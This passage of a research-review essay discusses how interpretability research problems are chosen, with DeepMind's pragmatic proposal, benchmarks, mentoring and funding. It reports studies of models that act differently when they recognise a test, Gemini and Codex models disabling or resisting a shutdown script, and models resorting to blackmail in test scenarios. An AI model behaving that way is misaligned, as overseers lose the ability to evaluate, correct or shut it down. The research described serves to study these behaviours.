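| Kind of work | In the lists | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The 2022 sequel calls for criticism of methods for explaining models; Sharkey and colleagues make testing one of three stages of research | Bricken and colleagues asked how to recognise good features, but proposed no baseline |
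| Use in safety work | A main reason for including a problem | Usually a distant aim, with no experiment attached |
| Theory | Sharkey and colleagues want better concepts as well as better tools | Questions about superposition and what counts as a feature |
| Larger models | Usually taken for granted, since the concern is about powerful systems | One of the commonest next steps |

The lists differ most on use in safety work. According to the sequel, successful transparency tools would reveal deception and let a person predict how a model will behave in a situation without testing it there. Bricken and colleagues listed larger models and better training methods, which a team could start on immediately. Researchers did both within 14 months, but nobody can yet make the predictions the sequel describes, except in narrow cases.

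Practical tests of SAEs, such as detecting harmful requests, were too far from the method for Bricken and colleagues to propose and too specific for a list that covered all of AI safety. Other teams were already running these tests when Sharkey and colleagues published their review in January 2025, the same month as AxBench and about two months before DeepMind's results. The review might otherwise have been expected to propose them, since it combined insiders' knowledge of the field with the wider view of a list.

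Open-problem lists can omit controls in the same way, because applying a method to a random network doesn't sound like an unsolved problem. Someone who reads "validate interpretability methods" on a list still has to think of using a random network as a control.

### Can anyone finish a broad problem?

Comparing uptake may be unfair, because a follow-up experiment is finished when somebody publishes the result, while researchers can make progress on a broad problem such as robustness for decades without finishing it. Whether a broad problem counts as solved can also depend on how it is worded. Hendrycks noted in 2021 that image classifiers recognised ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, but nobody had built one that was reliable on unusual digits.

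By a loose definition of uptake, researchers have taken up all five problems on the 2016 list, but by a strict one they have finished none. This is a good reason not to compare an uptake rate for the 2016 or 2021 list with the 14% for Nanda's.

A broad problem can still contain a narrow test. The 2022 sequel rated transparency low on tractability, citing researchers' failure to find special functions that another person had planted in a model. In the hidden-goal exercise of March 2025, SAEs helped researchers pass a version of that test, although semantic search also worked, so interpretability may not have been necessary. Transparency as a whole is no more finished than it was in 2022, but a low tractability rating today would need a different example.

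Such tests can mislead if researchers try to do well on the test instead of solving the problem. DeepMind's team gave the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a badly designed benchmark but miss every lie a model tells without writing this.

A yearly survey can at least record whether anyone is still working on a problem that has no good test. Shallow Review has a section called the "Graveyard" for research agendas known to be inactive, and a separate one for those that are active but published nothing that year. If a table like the one for Nanda's list added these two categories, readers could tell whether a blank entry meant that people had given up, were still working, or had never begun.

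## Choosing follow-ups: research taste, funding and other ways to steer a field

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed that researchers choose experiments by starting from a practical goal and working backward. The proposal came partly from the team's regrets about its work on SAEs. Some researchers objected that this kind of planning would steer the field away from discoveries.

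### From a goal to an experiment

The team's ultimate aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. Nobody can experiment on future AI systems, so the team works down to something it can test now:

1. Pick a "North Star", a smaller goal that would clearly help. In the team's worked example, it is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
2. Pick a proxy task on a current model. Success should make a researcher believe that the North Star is closer. Here, the task is to take a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, and suppress that recognition.
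3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Develop a new method only if these fail.
4. Keep checking that the proxy still tracks the goal.

In the example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour in Anthropic's safety tests rose from zero to about 8% after researchers weakened its recognition of the tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the method. The researchers took the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted those on one like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the safety tests. If the activations on the two prompts were (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), the difference would be (2, 0, −1), and subtracting it would turn an activation of (4, 2, 0) into (2, 2, 1).

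The DeepMind team stresses that a single pair of prompts was enough, but SAEs also contributed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations became more active later in the model's training, a sign that the problem was growing. The researchers also steered with some of those latents.

The project started with a question rather than a goal and a proxy task. Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it then resorted to blackmail more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not much help before that. The example therefore shows what a good proxy task looks like better than it shows how to find one.

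The team's own study of shutdown is a better example of trying simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't go on to look inside the model. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another organisation, Palisade, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

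The team also allows for open-ended projects. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, then looking for an objective test of the findings and trying something else if researchers can't find one. The team holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to larger models. *Toy Models of Superposition* might not have met that standard easily.

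### Would planning have prevented discoveries?

One commenter on the proposal asked readers to imagine that Newton and Darwin had to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. The example is a little unfair, because people forget the curiosity that led nowhere. But the DeepMind team concedes the objection may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. They argue only that the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, since most researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity. They have no count to support this, and say they find it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is.

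A project that Lindsey supervised suggests that a strict time limit could end some useful work too early. It began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They then had a practical question to test, which was whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task. The team attributes the success to early access to new models and excellent research taste, and doubts that many of its readers have these advantages.

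*An ambitious vision for interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of understanding networks completely, which the DeepMind team gave up. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without knowing why it works or when it will fail again. Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but would measure understanding itself. For example, a researcher can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its explanation and check whether the model still performs as well.

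Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to start with looser ones and tighten them. Gao thinks few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a stricter test, because it is better science but looks no more impressive than the last paper. There has still been progress. The IOI circuit of 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

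A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that if Gao only wants better-supported answers to particular questions, it is unclear why this isn't pragmatic interpretability too. The practical disagreement is then about which tests a result should pass, and a field can use both kinds. The work on neurons is a reason to keep both, because Arora and colleagues corrected a mistaken baseline by studying subject–verb agreement, which isn't an obvious proxy for any safety goal.

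### When success on a proxy misleads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains the difficulty. Success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet example, the steering vector may have weakened the model's belief that it was in a test, or it may have pushed the model towards misbehaviour directly. Either could raise the rate to 8%, but the result would show how the model behaves in real use only in the first case. The DeepMind team mentioned the second possibility in a footnote, thought it unlikely, and called it important to check.

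Within months, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a public model, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (2026), an AI-generated news summary of their work, reports that vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vectors did. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model's output often described the scenario as an evaluation. The researchers still thought Anthropic had probably found a real effect, but wanted more evidence.

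The evaluation awareness that researchers are trying to suppress may not be a single thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the user as testing its boundaries. Suppressing both kinds of awareness together could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common.

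The advice to start with simple methods has done better. In 2025 the DeepMind team couldn't think of any method it expected to beat steering at suppressing recognition of tests, but prompting did so in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The model in that study produces a marker when it takes a situation for an evaluation. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, and steering vectors did less well. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated the problem even in capable models. Steering may still be needed, because a more suspicious model might not believe its prompt.

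A different criticism is that performance and understanding are separate aims. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that researchers who use a model's internals take on extra work but must compete with methods that ignore the internals. In its account, the projects that survive are the ones that improve a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that the translation may describe structure that isn't in the activation.

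The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives someone can predict the smallest prompt change that would stop it, and then try that change. This is a good answer for a single project, but it doesn't settle whether a field that rewards scores will keep funding work whose uses are still unknown. Nobody has compared the results of teams that follow the pragmatic approach with those of teams that don't.

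### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments will prove worthwhile. Google DeepMind considers it most important in exploratory work, where researchers have no fixed task to help them decide which surprising result to pursue. Neel Nanda treats taste as a set of intuitions that people learn from experience and feedback. Feedback on a small decision, such as whether to distrust a graph, may come within hours, but feedback on the choice of a project can take months or years. To speed this up, Chris Olah has suggested that junior researchers write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor to rate them, and discuss the ratings that seem surprising. The DeepMind team advises people whose explorations keep failing to work on projects with a fixed task for a while, because the skills carry over.

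A mentor's ratings are a quick substitute for results, so this training works only if mentors can predict results. Some notable predictions in the field have failed, such as the DeepMind team's prediction about SAE probes. The team also says that in 2024 it would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would help with steering against an abstract concept such as being in a test. Hendrycks's early doubts about interpretability look better in hindsight, but they were about a whole area rather than a particular experiment. These few examples are weak evidence of how well mentors can predict results.

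No published study seems to have asked interpretability researchers to predict which experiments would matter and then scored their predictions. Such a study would have to include experiments the researchers expected to fail. Suppose someone rates 40 proposals and runs the top ten, and five of them change what other people do. If half of the other 30 would have done the same, the ratings were no better than chance. Running ten of those 30, chosen at random, would help test this. Few people want to spend months on experiments they rated poorly, though AI agents could reduce the work if someone funded the checking of their results.

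### Proposals, controls and benchmarks

Authors can make their proposals more specific with very little effort. Olsson and colleagues wrote only that future work could establish their claim about induction heads more firmly. They could have suggested removing the top 1% of induction heads from GPT-2 XL and comparing the loss of few-shot accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. They could also have said which result would count against the claim. Somebody might then have run the test in 2022. Yin and Steinhardt did make a specific proposal, to remove induction heads during training, and other researchers described an attempt within nine months. One case isn't enough to show that the specific wording led to the attempt. Better wording also wouldn't have helped with SAEs, because nobody had thought to propose the comparison that mattered.

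Journals and conferences could require certain baselines and controls, which would help when authors don't think of them or expect an unwelcome result. A rule that every new saliency method must also be run on a random network would have had the largest effect of any measure on the five cases, since it could have saved up to five years. No one has measured the effect of such rules in interpretability, and they can fail if authors choose a control that is easy to beat. The papers that compared SAE features with MLP outputs would have satisfied a rule requiring a baseline, but they used the wrong one. Even a control that seems obvious can be faulty, as the unrelated vectors about bookshelves turned out not to be neutral. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that researchers develop through continuous collaborative reviewing, which could let them replace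 a control once someone finds a fault in it.

The organisers of a shared benchmark choose the baselines, so individual authors don't have to. *AxBench* includes prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, and tests whether a method can both detect a concept and steer with it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether methods can find the circuit for a task and the place where a model stores a particular variable. On the second test, SAE features did no better than raw activations. If benchmarks like these had existed in 2023, designers of new SAEs would probably have learned of the weak practical results a year or so earlier. *AxBench* also gave Jørgensen and Hansen a specific result to challenge.

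Benchmarks fail when researchers improve the score without getting closer to the goal, or when the score is unreliable, as Chanin found for two SAEBench measures. Auditing games, a newer type of benchmark, are harder to satisfy with superficial improvements. They measure how much a tool helps an investigator find something that a model hides, as the hidden-goal exercise of March 2025 did. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it's unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find natural ones.

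### Replication and mentoring

A venue for replications gives people some credit for checking earlier work. The website that published the induction-heads paper also carried Adam Scherlis's replication, but this covered only two-layer models, where the evidence was already good. The test in large models still came late. The main weakness of replication as a remedy is that repeating an experiment can reveal errors but doesn't supply the experiment that the original authors left out. The study of GLM-5 was more informative because it added new controls to the method it repeated.

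Mentoring programmes supply labour and a more experienced person's judgement. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* came out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. The researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it treated its situation as an evaluation. They then used steering to make the model act as if it were in real use. Because they had planted the behaviour, they could tell more confidently than anyone could with Sonnet whether steering had worked.

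The DeepMind team supervised several other MATS projects. In one, students had to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. They tried several methods that failed before finding one that worked, which was to remove the activations for unwanted concepts during training. A newcomer working alone might have given up before then.

Mentoring could have helped most with small, neglected experiments such as the saliency control or a circuit made of neurons, because a modest paper is worth more to a student than to an established researcher. But no one appears to have measured whether mentoring programmes change which experiments get done. Their main risk is that students adopt their mentor's research taste. For example, if a mentor had believed in 2023 that studying neurons was hopeless, a dozen students would probably have worked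 on SAEs.

### Grants and prizes

Grants help most where cost was the obstacle, but that was true in few of the cases. A grant to train public SAEs in late 2023 might have brought the practical tests forward by several months. A grant can also make up for a lack of credit, because it pays for a control whether or not the result is surprising. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals is a real example, but it is too early to judge its effect. Targeted grants can fail when applicants use the funder's terms to describe work they already wanted to do, or when the funder's list leaves out the experiment that matters.

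A prize pays for results instead of plans. Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million for work that makes interpretability more general, useful, complete and able to cope with large models. It is especially interested in models that write code, because people can run code and check whether it works. The company warns against "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with each other. It wants comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and linear probes, and tests that an intervention hasn't damaged other abilities. In 2023, a prize with those terms would have given researchers a reason to run the SAE comparisons that Bricken and colleagues never proposed.

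Martian doesn't appear to have announced any winners, so the prize has no measured effect yet. It would probably do less to encourage control experiments, because judges are unlikely to give a large prize to someone who tested a popular method on a random network and found nothing wrong. Yet the field needs people to run such tests before they know the answer. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work for months without pay, although Martian plans to award grants as well.

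### When a few people steer the field

All these measures give some people more influence over what others study, and in a small field they are often the same people. Neel Nanda wrote the list of 200 problems, helped to write the pragmatic proposal, and leads the team that supervised the MATS projects. He also commented on Martian's call for work before it came out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey that many newcomers may read first, has 27 authors, six of whom are affiliated with Martian. None of this is improper, and a person with good judgement can save others a lot of wasted effort. But if that person is wrong, students, grant applicants and benchmark designers may all make the same mistake, and they will seem to have reached the same view independently.

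There are some safeguards. Gao and Nanda, who disagree about what the field should aim for, both commented on Martian's call. The survey describes pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six approaches and says that none is best for every purpose. The DeepMind team also describes reverse engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop.

Potts goes further and advises the field to diversify away from AI safety, where he thinks interpretability has yet to produce a clear success. For example, when GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they didn't need to find a circuit to do this. Potts would like more methods that use analysis to improve models, but acknowledges that this preference could also narrow the field.
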